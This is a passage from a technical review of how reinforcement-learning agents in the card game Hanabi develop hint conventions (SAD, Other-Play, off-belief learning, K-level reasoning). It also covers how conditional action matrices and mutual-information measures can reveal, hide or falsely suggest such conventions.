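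BAD and SAD solve this problem in different ways. In BAD, the agents explore whole codes together. An imaginary third party sees only what both players can see, and on each turn it draws up a complete list of instructions for Alice, with one action for every hand that she might see Bob holding. For example, the list might tell her to hint red if his newest card fits and to discard otherwise. Alice looks at Bob's hand and follows the list. Bob knows the list too, so when she hints red, he can rule out every hand for which it called for something else. The shortened update is

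P(hand | action) ∝ [1 if the list gives this action for this hand, otherwise 0] × P(hand).

The list is chosen at random, but the players share a random seed before the game, so they always get the same list. They can try "red means newest" in one game and "blue means newest" in another without Bob ever mistaking a random hint for a deliberate one. In Hanabi, BAD only approximates the calculation. It keeps a separate set of probabilities for each card and updates them from a sample of possible hands, 3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

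SAD drops the lists and the explicit beliefs. During training, Bob's network receives both the action Alice took and her greedy action, the one her network rates highest. Because the greedy action is never random, the terms with ε disappear from his update.

Hu and Foerster tested this on a two-step game that Foerster and colleagues had devised. Each player gets one of two cards and can see only their own. The first player chooses one of three actions, and the second player sees that action before choosing one too. The score depends on both cards and both actions. If both players always choose the second action, they score 8 points whatever the cards are, without communicating. They can score 10 every time, but only if the second player can infer the first player's card from the first player's action.

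Ordinary learning averaged about 9.5 points, matching BAD's result. When Hu and Foerster added the greedy action as an input and changed nothing else, the average rose to 9.97 over 100 seeds. This is good evidence that noise was preventing some pairs from settling on the best code. Because of its payoffs, this game does not test whether strangers would choose the same code. Hayler and colleagues therefore altered a similar game, Tiny Hanabi, in 2026 so that it had two mirror-image codes with identical payoffs, and kept a safe option worth 8.

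The extra input matters less in Hanabi than the small game suggests. With two players, SAD's average self-play score was only 0.04 points higher than that of a similar method without the greedy action. The difference was larger with five players, 22.06 to 21.18. When Hu and colleagues retrained both methods in 2021 with faster software and much more data, the two-player averages were 24.26 with SAD and 24.27 without it. Showing the greedy action may help codes form, but with enough games two-player agents reach about the same score without it.

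SAD agents often play cards whose colour and rank they do not know, yet they score very well. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents must be using codes unrelated to the literal content of the hints. They illustrate this kind of code with "hinting red means play the second card", but do not say how often it occurs.

### Other-Play and the permuted colours

Other-Play makes a code such as "red means newest, blue means discard" useless during training. Hu and colleagues add the following steps to ordinary self-play:

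1. Before each game, the training program draws a random permutation of the five colours for each player separately. There are 120 possible permutations.
2. It translates everything a player sees into that player's colour names, including the partner's cards, the stacks, the discards and the hints.
3. The player's network chooses a move in its own colour names, and the program translates the move back before carrying it out.
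4. The network learns from the score in the usual way.

Suppose Alice's permutation turns blue into "red", while Bob's turns blue into "green". When Alice's network chooses to hint "red", the program gives a blue hint, and Bob's network receives it as "green". Bob's network receives the same colour that Alice's network chose only one time in five. If both copies used red and green hints to mean different things, Bob's would misread this hint and the team would lose points. The method looks for the policy π that maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all permutations φ, where J is the team's expected score and φ(π) is the same policy with its colours relabelled.

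The translation preserves the literal information in a hint. If Alice points out Bob's blue cards and the blue stack is at 2, Bob's network receives a hint about "green" cards and sees a "green" stack at 2, so it can draw the same conclusions as before. The translation also leaves ranks and positions unchanged, and Bob can still tell a colour hint from a number hint. Hu and colleagues can't permute the ranks in the same way because that would change the game. Players must build each stack from 1 to 5, and the deck has three 1s but only one 5 of each colour.

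Any convention that treats the colours alike can therefore still develop. It may depend on a card's position, its age, or whether a hint gives a colour or a number. A number can even serve as an arbitrary code, since the partner receives a hint of 4 unchanged. The agent for which every colour hint meant "play your fifth card" developed a convention that treats the colours alike.

Most agents trained with Other-Play learn to use number hints to tell their partner to play a card. Hu and colleagues played with one such agent, charted its responses, and found that it tended to use colour hints either to tell the partner to save a card or to narrow down the meaning of a number hint that followed. Experienced human players don't typically play this way, but the researchers found it easy to understand.

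### Rank Bot and Color Bot

Hu and colleagues use the name Rank Bot for agents that follow the usual number-based convention. They describe a game in which the red stack has reached 2 and the partner has just drawn a red 3. Rank Bot hints 3, and the partner plays the new card, assuming it is red. An agent with the opposite convention would hint red.

Taken literally, neither hint makes the card likely to be playable. Suppose that only the red stack needs a 3, and that the partner can see no 3s and no red cards apart from the two on the stack. Two of the ten 3s are red, so after a hint of 3 the card has a 20% chance of being playable. Two of the eight remaining red cards are 3s, so after a red hint the chance is 25%. In both cases, the partner's only good reason to play the card is that Alice chose to point at it.

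Hu and colleagues report that Other-Play consistently leads to number hints, but don't explain why. Its colour permutation can't be the whole explanation, because a rule such as "play the card that a colour hint touches" is also unaffected by it. Agents may learn to play cards after number hints because this is already safe with 1s on the first turn, then extend the habit to higher ranks. On that turn, even a partner who reads a hint of 1 literally has good reason to play the card, while most of the cards that fit a colour hint are unplayable. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

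Hu and colleagues later looked back at twelve of the original Other-Play runs. Only one had become colour-based, and it was the worst partner for the others. To get such an agent reliably, they gave Color Bot an extra reward for colour hints during the first half of training, then removed the reward for the second half to eliminate any habits that existed only because of it.

The agents kept using colour hints after the bonus ended, as one would expect of a convention. Once Bob treats a colour hint as a request to play, the pair loses points if Alice alone switches to number hints or Bob alone stops responding. The bonus determined which convention the pair adopted, and the ordinary score was enough to maintain it.

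But Hu and colleagues report that the bonus also led to arbitrary conventions, and that the results became more consistent when they hid the input field that records the last action. They do not explain why this helped. It may have helped because the field gives Bob's network a direct label for Alice's hint, to which the network can attach any response. Without the field, it has to work from what the hint has revealed about the cards. A network with memory could still compare its knowledge before and after the hint, so hiding the field would discourage arbitrary codes without ruling them out.

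Color Bot is a useful test partner but poor evidence of what agents learn on their own. Its preference for colour comes from a bonus the researchers gave it, and it lacks an input that other agents have.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning (OBL) starts by preventing conventions and then lets them back in one level at a time. At level 1, the training works as follows:

1. Two players make random moves. Another network, called the belief model, learns to predict a player's hand from that player's record of the game. Random hints reveal nothing about the purpose of the player who gives them, so the model learns only what follows from their content.
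2. The level 1 agent then begins to play games of its own. Whenever it has to learn how good a move is, the training program replaces its real hand with one drawn from the belief model.
3. In this imagined game, the program carries out the move and lets the partner reply, using the policy that is still in training.
4. The points from those two moves, plus the network's estimate of what will follow, become the target that the network learns to predict.

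OBL breaks the loop by which a red hint comes to mean "play your second card" in self-play. When the training program estimates the value of Bob playing his second card after a hint, it deals him a new hand that matches the hint's literal content. Alice's choice of red doesn't make the second card in that new hand any more likely to be playable, so Bob has no reason to learn the code.

Hu and colleagues add that giving agents the literal probabilities as an extra input would not have the same effect, because the agents could still develop conventions around that input. The input would then no longer mean what it was supposed to.

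"Off-Belief Learning" also proves that, for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of moves, the exact procedure has only one result. Each level takes its beliefs from the level below, and these do not change during training. The value of a move therefore depends only on later moves, and can in principle be worked out backwards from the end of the game. In self-play, however, beliefs and policy depend on each other, so many combinations can be stable. The proof assumes that players take turns, and real networks only approximate the exact procedure. In the cat-or-dog game, separate runs began to differ at higher levels because small errors in rare situations grew from one level to the next.

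The researchers build level 2 by training a new belief model on games played by level 1 agents and repeating the procedure. Level 1 agents act with a purpose, so their choices carry information. For example, if a partner avoids a move that looks good, a level 2 agent can infer that the partner has probably seen a reason not to make it.

Hu and colleagues trace OBL's later conventions to the order in which level 1 gives its hints. When level 1 has to tell its partner both the colour and the rank of a card, as it often does, it starts with the hint that makes the partner more likely to have a playable card, judging by public information alone. Early in the game, with a red 1 for example, that is usually the rank, but later it may be the colour. Suppose that the red stack has reached 3 and the only unseen red cards are two 4s and the 5. A red hint gives the card a two-in-three chance of being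 playable. If the partner can see no 4s and no other stack needs one, a hint of 4 gives it only a one-in-five chance, because eight of the ten 4s are other colours.

A level 1 agent doesn't use the order of its hints as a code, because its partner doesn't read anything into the order. But the belief model for level 2 learns from level 1's games that a card that gets a colour hint first, in this kind of position, is often one the partner is trying to get played. A level 2 agent can then play the card without waiting for the second hint. Its partner can therefore omit that hint, which makes the pattern even clearer in the games used to train level 3, and the conventions become stronger and more detailed.

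This account comes from a qualitative look at the agents' games, but in 2026 Fukushima and Puphal published figures that fit it. They sorted the cards that agents played according to their latest hints. Their table also includes people from a public Hanabi site whose community publishes and teaches its own system of conventions.

| Share of all plays | OBL level 1 | OBL level 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
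| Immediately after a colour hint touched the card | 18.1% | 40.4% | 29.0% |
| Immediately after a number hint touched the card | 36.9% | 24.3% | 24.5% |
| After an earlier hint | 40.6% | 33.7% | 41.1% |
| No hint had touched the card | 4.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |

At level 1, number hints led to an immediate play twice as often as colour hints did, but by level 5 colour hints led to one more often. This change could arise without colour hints acquiring a new meaning, since agents at different levels also reach different positions. But at level 5, immediate plays after colour hints succeed much more often than the hints' literal content predicts, which supports the idea that the choice of a colour hint carries extra information. Level 5 comes from the archive of trained agents that Hu and colleagues released, though they did not include it in their published results.

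The agents' scores with other partners are consistent with this. OBL's average with Color Bot rises from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With Rank Bot it rises from 10.83 at level 1 to 15.99 at level 2, then falls to 14.46 at level 4. The higher levels seem to have moved towards using colour hints to ask for a play. They still appear to use number hints, since Hu and colleagues found that they play about as many cards known only by colour as cards known only by rank, as people do.

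In OBL, the researchers fix how each level interprets past moves before that level starts to learn. An ordinary self-play agent doesn't pass through these levels. In self-play, one player's chance preference can start a code at any point, so SAD's codes need not have grown out of sensible literal hints.

### Learning to exploit a fixed partner

A code can also develop when only one partner is learning. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a series of agents in which each level learned the best reply to the level below. Level 1 learned to play with a partner who moved at random, level 2 with level 1, and so on up to level 5. Each agent expects the level below to make its partner's future moves as well as its past ones, whereas OBL uses the lower level only to interpret past moves.

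Cui and colleagues first trained the levels one after another, freezing each before starting the next. The level 5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agents they had trained with, but only 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. The researchers attribute the drop to arbitrary "handshakes" between neighbouring levels.

These handshakes differ from the conventions of self-play because the frozen agent can't adapt to the one that is learning. Level 5 may just be exploiting habits that level 4 would have with any partner. The scores are consistent with this. Two copies of the same level 5 agent average 16.97, almost six points less than level 5 scores with its own level 4, and they would probably do better if the code were equally useful in both seats.

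When Cui and colleagues trained all five levels at the same time, most of the loss disappeared. Level 5 agents then averaged 23.47 points with the level 4 agent from their own run and 23.16 with level 4 agents from other runs. Each agent's partner kept changing during training, so the agent gained less from memorising its partner's habits. To check this, the researchers trained belief models on games by level 1 agents. Prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 1.58 on games by the finished agent alone and 1.70 on games by versions saved throughout training. A changing partner's moves reveal less about the cards, which pushes the learner to rely more on literal information.

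Some of the lost points did not come directly from misread hints. With unfamiliar level 4 partners, the agents trained one at a time lost all three lives in about 20% of games, compared with 0.4% with their own partners, although the rate varied greatly between runs. In more than 90% of these losses, the network predicted that the fatal play would gain points and that safe moves such as discarding would lose them. Cui and colleagues take these nonsensical estimates as a sign that the agent had reached positions it had never learned to handle.

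### Conventions that designers supply

Some recent agents are given conventions instead of having to discover them. Fukushima and colleagues describe 2025 work by Bredell and colleagues, who added human-style conventions to the actions an agent can choose from. The agent can still learn when a convention is useful, and it may ignore one that doesn't help. But if a researcher finds one of these conventions in the agent's play, it most likely came from the designers. To find out whether self-play would have led to the same convention, the researcher would have to retrain the agent without the added actions.

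## The conditional action matrix: charting responses to a partner's action

David Wu looked for BAD's conventions by reading a sample of its games, and he often had too few examples to be sure of a rule. Researchers can cover many more moves by having an agent play with a copy of itself and counting how it replies to each of its partner's actions. The resulting table, called a conditional action matrix, estimates P(next action | partner's last action). Several Hanabi studies since 2019 include one.

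### Building the matrix

1. Take one trained agent, switch off its exploratory moves, and let it play many games with its own copy. Most studies use 1,000.
2. For every turn after the first, record the partner's last action and the agent's reply.
3. Count how often each pair occurs. Enter the counts in a table with one row for each action by the partner and one column for each reply.
4. Divide each count by the total for its row, so that the row adds up to 100%.
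5. Draw the table as a heat map, with a colour for each cell that depends on its percentage.

A two-player game has 20 possible actions, so the full matrix has 400 cells. Studies usually label the actions as follows.

| Label | Action |
|---|---|
| C1 to C5 | Hint one of the five colours |
| R1 to R5 | Hint rank 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| P1 to P5 | Play the first, second, third, fourth or fifth card in the hand |
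| D1 to D5 | Discard the first, second, third, fourth or fifth card in the hand |

The number means something different in each group. R5 is a hint about 5s, while P5 plays the card in the fifth position, which is normally the newest. The colours have no natural order, so C5 is a hint about the colour the software lists last.

Here is an example with invented counts. To save space, it shows only four of the partner's actions and combines most replies into one column.

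| Partner's action | P1 | P5 | D1 | Any other reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 20 (5%) | 360 (90%) | 10 (2.5%) | 10 (2.5%) | 400 |
| C2 | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) | 140 (70%) | 20 (10%) | 200 |
| R1 | 150 (25%) | 150 (25%) | 60 (10%) | 240 (40%) | 600 |
| D1 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 240 (30%) | 480 (60%) | 800 |
| All four | 220 (11%) | 580 (29%) | 450 (22.5%) | 750 (37.5%) | 2,000 |

After a hint of colour 1, the agent plays its fifth card nine times in ten. It plays that card in only 29% of all its replies, so the hint looks like a request to play it. After a hint of colour 2, it discards its first card 70% of the time, compared with 22.5% overall, which looks like a discard signal. After a hint of rank 1, it plays its first and fifth cards equally often. It might be playing whichever card the hint touched, but the table doesn't include that information. After the partner discards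 a first card, the agent discards its own first card 30% of the time, not far above its overall rate, so the partner's discard probably gives it little information.

The bottom row is needed for these comparisons, because a default discard like BAD's will be common after almost any action.

### The full tables of 2019

Bard and colleagues printed the whole matrix as percentages for three agents trained with the Rainbow method and two trained with ACHA. They added a row showing how often each agent takes each action. The table below shows how often three of these agents responded to a number hint by playing their fifth card.

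| Partner's hint | First Rainbow agent | Second Rainbow agent | First ACHA agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% | 42% |
| 3 | 47% | 48% | 24% |
| 4 | 37% | 43% | 31% |
| 5 | 28% | 23% | 4% |

The two Rainbow agents came from separate training runs, but their percentages are never more than six points apart. Bard and colleagues found that Rainbow agents generally hint numbers to show that the newest card is playable. They rarely hint colours, and no colour seems to have a meaning of its own. One likely reason the runs are so similar is that Rainbow agents remember only the last action, which leaves them fewer strategies to choose from.

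The ACHA agent plays its fourth card 55% of the time after a hint of 4 or 5, compared with 12% after a hint of 1. A 5 can be played only on a stack that has reached 4, so knowing that a card is a 5 is seldom a reason to play it at once. The agent may therefore be using the number partly to show its partner which position to play.

The same agent discards its fourth card after 37% to 45% of colour hints, whatever the colour, compared with 10% of its moves overall. According to Bard and colleagues, another ACHA agent uses different colours to indicate which card to play. Agents trained with this method can score about equally well and still use colour hints for opposite purposes.

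The first ACHA agent also seems to signal without giving a hint. When its partner discards its fifth card, the agent plays its own fourth card 42% of the time, but it almost never does so after any other discard. Seeing the discarded card usually reveals little about the agent's fourth card, so the signal is probably the partner's choice of which card to discard. Later studies mostly omit this part of the matrix.

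### Best agents and their worst partners

The best-known conditional action matrices are in the 2020 study of Other-Play. Hu and colleagues drew eight heat maps, two for each of the four training methods they compared. For each method, the upper map shows the agent with the highest cross-play score, and the lower map shows the partner with which it scored worst. Each map averages over all turns of 1,000 games that the agent shown played with a copy of itself.

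The maps show a quarter of the full matrix, with the ten hints as rows and the ten plays and discards as columns. They omit hints given in reply to hints, and all replies to plays and discards. Hu and colleagues present each map as a proxy that can be used to "roughly decipher conventions".

The two SAD agents have very different matrices, so they lose points together even though each follows its own convention correctly. The better agent hints colour 5 to tell its partner to discard its first card, while its worst partner uses the same hint to mean "play your second card". When the better agent gives this hint, its partner plays the second card instead of discarding the first, and the team may lose a life. When the partner gives it, the better agent discards its first card and keeps the playable one.

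The two agents were not playing together when Hu and colleagues collected these counts, so a reader can predict a misunderstanding from the maps but can't tell how often it happened. The researchers also picked the worst partner for each agent, so the contrast is probably greater than between two typical SAD agents.

For SAD with Other-Play, the better agent uses colour hints to save cards or clarify later number hints. Its worst partner interprets every colour hint as "play your fifth card", which is the newest. If the better agent hints a colour to protect a card, this partner plays its newest card.

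Hu and colleagues based their reading of the better agent partly on their own games with it, and could hardly have reached that reading from the matrix alone. A "save this card" hint means that the partner should not discard the card, and many different replies are consistent with that. A colour hint that clarifies a later number hint affects a move at least two turns later, but the matrix pairs each action only with the reply that immediately follows.

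The same study includes maps for a method that trains several agents together. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents, and the agents in each population took turns as each other's partners. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together, not far below the 23.5 they averaged within their own population. But maps of one agent from each population show that the two used colour hints in very different ways.

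They explain that these agents seldom hint colours, so the disagreement rarely matters. The percentages in a row don't show how often the partner gave a hint, because they add up to 100% whether the partner gave it ten thousand times or ten. The extra row in the 2019 tables gives this frequency.

### What colour symmetry predicts

Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so part of the matrix is predictable for an agent that treats them alike. If someone renamed the colours in everything such an agent had seen, it would make the same move under the new names. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, call such a policy equivariant.

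Renaming red as blue turns a red hint into a blue one, but it leaves "play your fifth card" unchanged, because positions have no colour. It also turns each possible game into another that is equally likely, since every colour has the same ten cards. For every game in which the agent plays its fifth card after a red hint, there is therefore an equally likely game in which it does so after a blue hint. For any two colours i and j and any position k,

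P(Pk | Ci) = P(Pk | Cj) and P(Dk | Ci) = P(Dk | Cj).

The five colour rows should therefore be the same in the quarter of the matrix that most studies print. Small differences will remain because the researcher counts a limited number of games. If the partner hints each colour 400 times and the true rate in some cell is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points. The number rows can differ, since a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game.

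An agent fails this test if its partner discards its first card after colour 4 but not after the other colours. The worst partner of SAD with Other-Play passes because it gives all five colours the same arbitrary meaning. The first ACHA agent of 2019, whose training predates Other-Play, nearly passes. Equal colour rows rule out codes that depend on which colour the partner names, but the agent may still have other codes, and the rows don't show how it was trained.

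### Making an agent treat colours alike

Muglich and colleagues developed a way to impose this symmetry on an already trained agent. On each turn, their program gives the network the same situation under several different namings of the colours, translates its outputs back and averages them. Using all 120 namings would take too much computing, so they used either five, which shift the colours around a circle, or ten, which add the same shifts with the order reversed. The five shifts alone can turn any colour into any other, so both versions should make the colour rows equal.

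Muglich and colleagues drew matrices for one agent from each of several methods before and after this change, again from 1,000 games. For the agent trained by independent Q-learning (IQL), a self-play method, a hint of the fourth colour meant "discard your first card" before the change. Afterwards, the agent's actions and responses became more consistent. The paper also includes matrices for SAD, Other-Play and agents already trained with the five or ten namings, but it describes only the IQL matrices in words.

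By the symmetry argument, the averaging must make the original SAD agent's five colour rows match, even if they were unrelated before. Other-Play already encourages matching rows, so its map should change less. The agents trained with the five or ten namings also went through the averaging before the researchers mapped them, so their colour rows should match too. The cross-play scores help show how much the change mattered.

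| Average cross-play score | SAD | IQL | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 2.52 | 10.53 | 15.32 |
| Averaged over five namings | 3.61 | 13.57 | 16.07 |
| Averaged over ten namings | 3.61 | 13.62 | 16.48 |

Agents that had also trained with the namings averaged 15.45 with five and 16.08 with ten. The averaging has no effect on an agent that already treats the colours exactly alike, so Muglich and colleagues conclude from the improvement in Other-Play that it had not made its agents fully symmetric. The colour rows may therefore differ by more than chance even in an Other-Play map.

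SAD gained only about one point, perhaps because its agents have clashing codes that don't depend on colour, such as different meanings for number hints. The averaging may also have destroyed useful codes without replacing them. Suppose an agent plays its first card after one colour hint, its second after another, and so on up to the fifth. Averaging over the five namings of the colours would give each card the same 20% chance of being played, so every colour row would be flat and the partner could no longer request a particular card. Muglich and colleagues warn more generally that averaging very different responses leads towards random play.

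Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) extended the idea beyond colours in *Expected Return Symmetries*. They looked for ways to swap any two of the 20 actions without lowering a well-trained agent's score by much. For each swap, they trained a network to alter what the agent observed so that its policy would still work. They tried 64 of the 190 possible swaps, kept the 11 that preserved scores best, and used these in place of colour permutations in Other-Play.

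The new agents averaged 21.64 points in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents that trained with colour permutations. The researchers then drew the matrix of the best cross-play agent from each group. The two matrices show similar conventions. In both, a number hint tends to mean "play your fifth card", but the agent from the new method uses the signal more consistently. This consistency may explain part of the 13-point gap between the groups' averages. The rest could come from the other agents in each group, which the matrices don't cover.

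### One agent and its training method

For their 2022 maps, Muglich and colleagues chose one agent at random from each method. This avoids cherry-picking, but a single agent is weak evidence about the method as a whole. If half of a method's training runs learn one code and half learn another, two randomly chosen agents from that method will disagree half the time. A difference between one SAD map and one Other-Play map could therefore come from the particular runs chosen rather than from the methods.

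A single map can also miss a convention altogether. If one training run in five develops a particular code, the map of a randomly chosen agent has a 20% chance of showing it. With maps of 12 independently trained agents, the chance that at least one shows it rises to 93%.

The 2020 and 2025 studies chose the agent with the best cross-play score. This introduces a bias, because such an agent probably has conventions that many other agents share, or few conventions that its partners can misread.

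Results for the same method can also vary between studies. Muglich and colleagues warned in 2022 that average cross-play scores depend heavily on seeds, network design and other training settings. Agents trained with colour permutations averaged 15.32 in the 2020 study and 8.61 in the 2025 study, which used a different learning algorithm. Mapping several runs, as Bard and colleagues did for Rainbow, gives some evidence of whether a convention is typical of the method or specific to one agent.

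### Choosing a convention with an instruction

Researchers can also choose a convention for an agent to learn, then use the matrix to check whether it did. Cui and colleagues gave their Color Bot a bonus of 0.25 points for every colour hint. Hu and Sadigh used written instructions instead in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023).

They first tried this in a small game with five balls, some worth +1 point and the rest −1. Only Alice can see the values. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. If he takes a ball, it goes back on the table but is now worth −1. Bob bases his choice only on Alice's last two numbers, so his entire policy fits in a 25-cell grid with one action in each cell.

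Two ordinary training runs produced different grids, and both policies were optimal. When Hu and Sadigh instructed Bob to select the same number as his partner, all ten runs learned a policy that people would find natural, in which Bob takes the ball that Alice names and ends the game when she repeats a number. A grid like this cannot fully represent a Hanabi policy. The agent's choice in Hanabi can depend on the whole history of the game, so the matrix can only average over those histories.

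For Hanabi, the researchers wrote two instructions. The colour version tells the agent to play the cards that a colour hint points out, and suggests hinting colours to its partner. The rank version says the same about rank hints. For each possible last action by the partner and each possible reply, they asked a language model, GPT-3.5, whether the agent should make that reply under the instruction. The answers form a table much like a conditional action matrix, but made before the agent has played any games. During training, the agent favours the replies marked "yes", though this preference weakens over time.

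After training, Hu and Sadigh mapped which plays followed which hints. All the agents mostly played their newest card. The agent without an instruction used both colour and number hints to get cards played, while the instructed agents relied heavily on the kind of hint their instruction named.

Hu and Sadigh calculated these maps differently, dividing each count by the total for the whole table instead of its row, so a bright cell means that a pair of actions is common. In the invented table, playing the fifth card after colour 1 would become 360 / 2,000, or 18%. Discarding the first card after colour 2 would become 7%, slightly less than the 7.5% for playing the first card after a hint of 1. But the agent makes that discard after 70% of colour 2 hints, and that play after only 25% of hints of 1. This version makes it easier to compare how often agents use each kind of hint, but harder to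 find a reliable convention that they rarely use.

Hu and Sadigh say the maps alone do not prove that the agents follow their instructions, because the card an agent plays may have nothing to do with the hint. They therefore recorded what the agent knew about each card when it played it, from hints or from counting cards. In at least 98% of plays, the agent knew the card's colour, rank or both. The colour-instructed agents played more cards known by colour, and the rank-instructed agents played more cards known by rank. These results make it much less likely that the agents used hints as a code for unrelated cards, as SAD does.

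Ten people also played with the agents. Each person played with one instructed agent without seeing its instruction, and with the other after reading its instruction. People averaged 7.80 points (standard error 3.23) without the instruction and 18.70 (standard error 2.18) with it, and they lost six in ten games without it and one in ten with it. The test was small, but the difference in scores is large compared with the standard errors. The instructions described the agents' play well enough for a stranger to use them, which a heat map of an agent playing with its own copy could not have shown.

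## How a chart can hide a convention or show a false one

A conditional action matrix averages over every situation in which the partner took a given action. This averaging can hide a rule that the agent always follows, or make two actions look connected when each depends only on the situation. Both effects are easiest to see by measuring how much one action reveals about another in small constructed examples.

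### Mutual information

The usual measure is mutual information. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, give it as

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log [P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y))].

Here X is Alice's hint, Y is Bob's reply, and the sum runs over every pair of hint and reply. P(x,y) is how often the pair occurs, and P(x) P(y) is how often it would occur if hint and reply were unrelated. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 if the hint and reply are unrelated, and 1 if the hint determines which of two equally likely replies Bob will make.

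Conditional mutual information takes account of a third variable Z, such as the state of the game:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ P(x,y,z) log [P(x,y|z) / (P(x|z) P(y|z))].

This means calculating the mutual information separately in each situation, then averaging the results, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The average measures how much the hint helps someone who already knows the situation predict the reply.

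### A hidden convention

In this constructed example, Alice and Bob use two colour hints, C1 and C2, whose meanings swap between two contexts. Both players can see the number of hint tokens, so context A might be an even number before the hint and context B an odd number. The contexts are equally likely, and Alice gives C1 and C2 equally often in each.

| Context | Alice's hint | Bob's reply | Share of cases |
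|---|---|---|---|
| A | C1 | Plays first card | 25% |
| A | C2 | Plays fifth card | 25% |
| B | C1 | Plays fifth card | 25% |
| B | C2 | Plays first card | 25% |

After C1, Bob plays his first card half the time and his fifth card half the time, and he does the same after C2, so all four cells of the chart contain 50%. Each pair of hint and reply occurs in 25% of cases, as often as it would if hint and reply were unrelated (½ × ½). Every logarithm in the mutual information formula is therefore log 1 = 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

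Within context A, only two hint-reply pairs occur, each half the time. If hint and reply were unrelated, each pair would occur a quarter of the time. The base-2 logarithm of ½ / ¼ is 1, and context B gives the same result, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. The chart makes Bob's replies look random even though he follows the code every time.

Partial cancellation can also mislead. If context A made up 70% of cases, Bob would play his first card after 70% of C1 hints and 30% of C2 hints, and the mutual information would be 0.12 bits. A reader would probably mistake the convention for a loose habit.

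*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses the same arithmetic to warn against attributing the whole bit to one source. Like the hint, the context alone gives 0 bits about Bob's reply, but it gives 1 bit to someone who already knows the hint, so the information comes from the two together.

### A false convention

The second constructed example reverses the first. In public state X, Alice always hints R1 and Bob plays his first card. In state Y, she always hints R2 and he plays his fifth card. In both states, he would play the same card whatever she did. Bob may already know from earlier hints which card is safe, for instance, so Alice uses her turn to describe other cards.

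| Public state | Alice's hint | Bob's reply | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | R1 | Plays first card | 50% |
| Y | R2 | Plays fifth card | 50% |

The chart shows Bob playing his first card after every R1 and his fifth after every R2. Each pair occurs half the time, instead of the quarter expected if hint and reply were unrelated, so the mutual information is 1 bit, as it would be for a perfect code. But in state X only one hint and one reply occur, so both have probability 1 and the conditional mutual information is log 1, or 0 bits. Someone who knows the state can predict Bob's reply without looking at the hint.

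Conditioning on the situation raises the result from 0 bits to 1 in the first example, so it does more than subtract the situation's influence. James and colleagues explain that conditioning removes information that the hint and the situation both give about the reply, and adds information that they give only in combination. The false convention consists entirely of the first kind of information, and the hidden one entirely of the second. A real matrix may contain some of each, so neither the conditioned nor the unconditioned figure is enough by itself.

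### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide communication into two parts. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from its partner would make it behave differently than an empty message would. These definitions are loose, and most agents that can communicate will meet them to some degree. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, loosens the second further by counting an agent as listening even if it disregards a message after processing it.

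Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent picks an action and a table of payoffs determines both scores. The payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents could see them and could send each other a message before acting, with no effect on the payoffs. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, was clearly above zero, and in some pairs one agent plainly announced its next action.

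They then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw it. The original messages could no longer have any effect, but they remained just as closely related to the sender's actions.

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages replaced at random | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
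| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows help explain why. Each agent normally used one network to choose both actions and messages, with separate outputs only at the end. To choose an action, the network had to group situations by which action suited them, and the message output used the same grouping. Even an untrained message output therefore produced messages that matched the actions. With separate networks, most of the relationship between messages and actions disappeared.

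The agents gained little from the messages because they could already see the payoffs. Lowe and colleagues trained other networks to predict an agent's action, and these predicted it about as well without the agent's message as with it.

The researchers proposed a metric called the causal influence of communication to measure listening directly. They hold a game fixed, substitute each possible message in turn, and calculate how much the receiver's action probabilities change. In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the metric was within 2% of its value when messages have no effect.

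Lowe and colleagues also examined an older measure, instantaneous coordination, which is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action, pooled over all games. For hints and replies, this is the mutual information of a conditional action matrix. They show that it can completely fail to detect that an agent is listening. If one agent truthfully announces its action and the other picks the best response, that response depends on the payoffs as well as the message. When pooled over games with random payoffs, the measure is 0, as it is for the hidden convention.

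They nevertheless list positive instantaneous coordination as sufficient evidence of listening. The false convention is a counterexample because it scores 1 bit even though the receiver would have made the same plays without the hints. The measure is reliable evidence of listening only when sender and receiver have no shared information that could explain both actions, and Hanabi players share most of what they see.

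### A hint is not a free message

Lowe and colleagues studied only messages that use up no resources and have no effect except through the receiver. A Hanabi hint uses up a token and has literal content, so both parts of their definition are too easy to meet, even without a convention. Alice can hint red only if Bob has a red card, so her hints are related to what she sees even if she picks them at random. Bob will treat a card differently once he knows it is a 5, so he counts as listening even if he ignores why she gave the hint.

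Fukushima and colleagues point out that even random hints reveal slightly more than their content, because the number of legal hints depends on the hand. Suppose a red hint touches only Bob's first card. If his hand contains three colours and two ranks, Alice has five legal hints and picks this one a fifth of the time. If it contains five colours and five ranks, she has ten and picks it a tenth of the time. The hint is twice as likely with the less varied hand.

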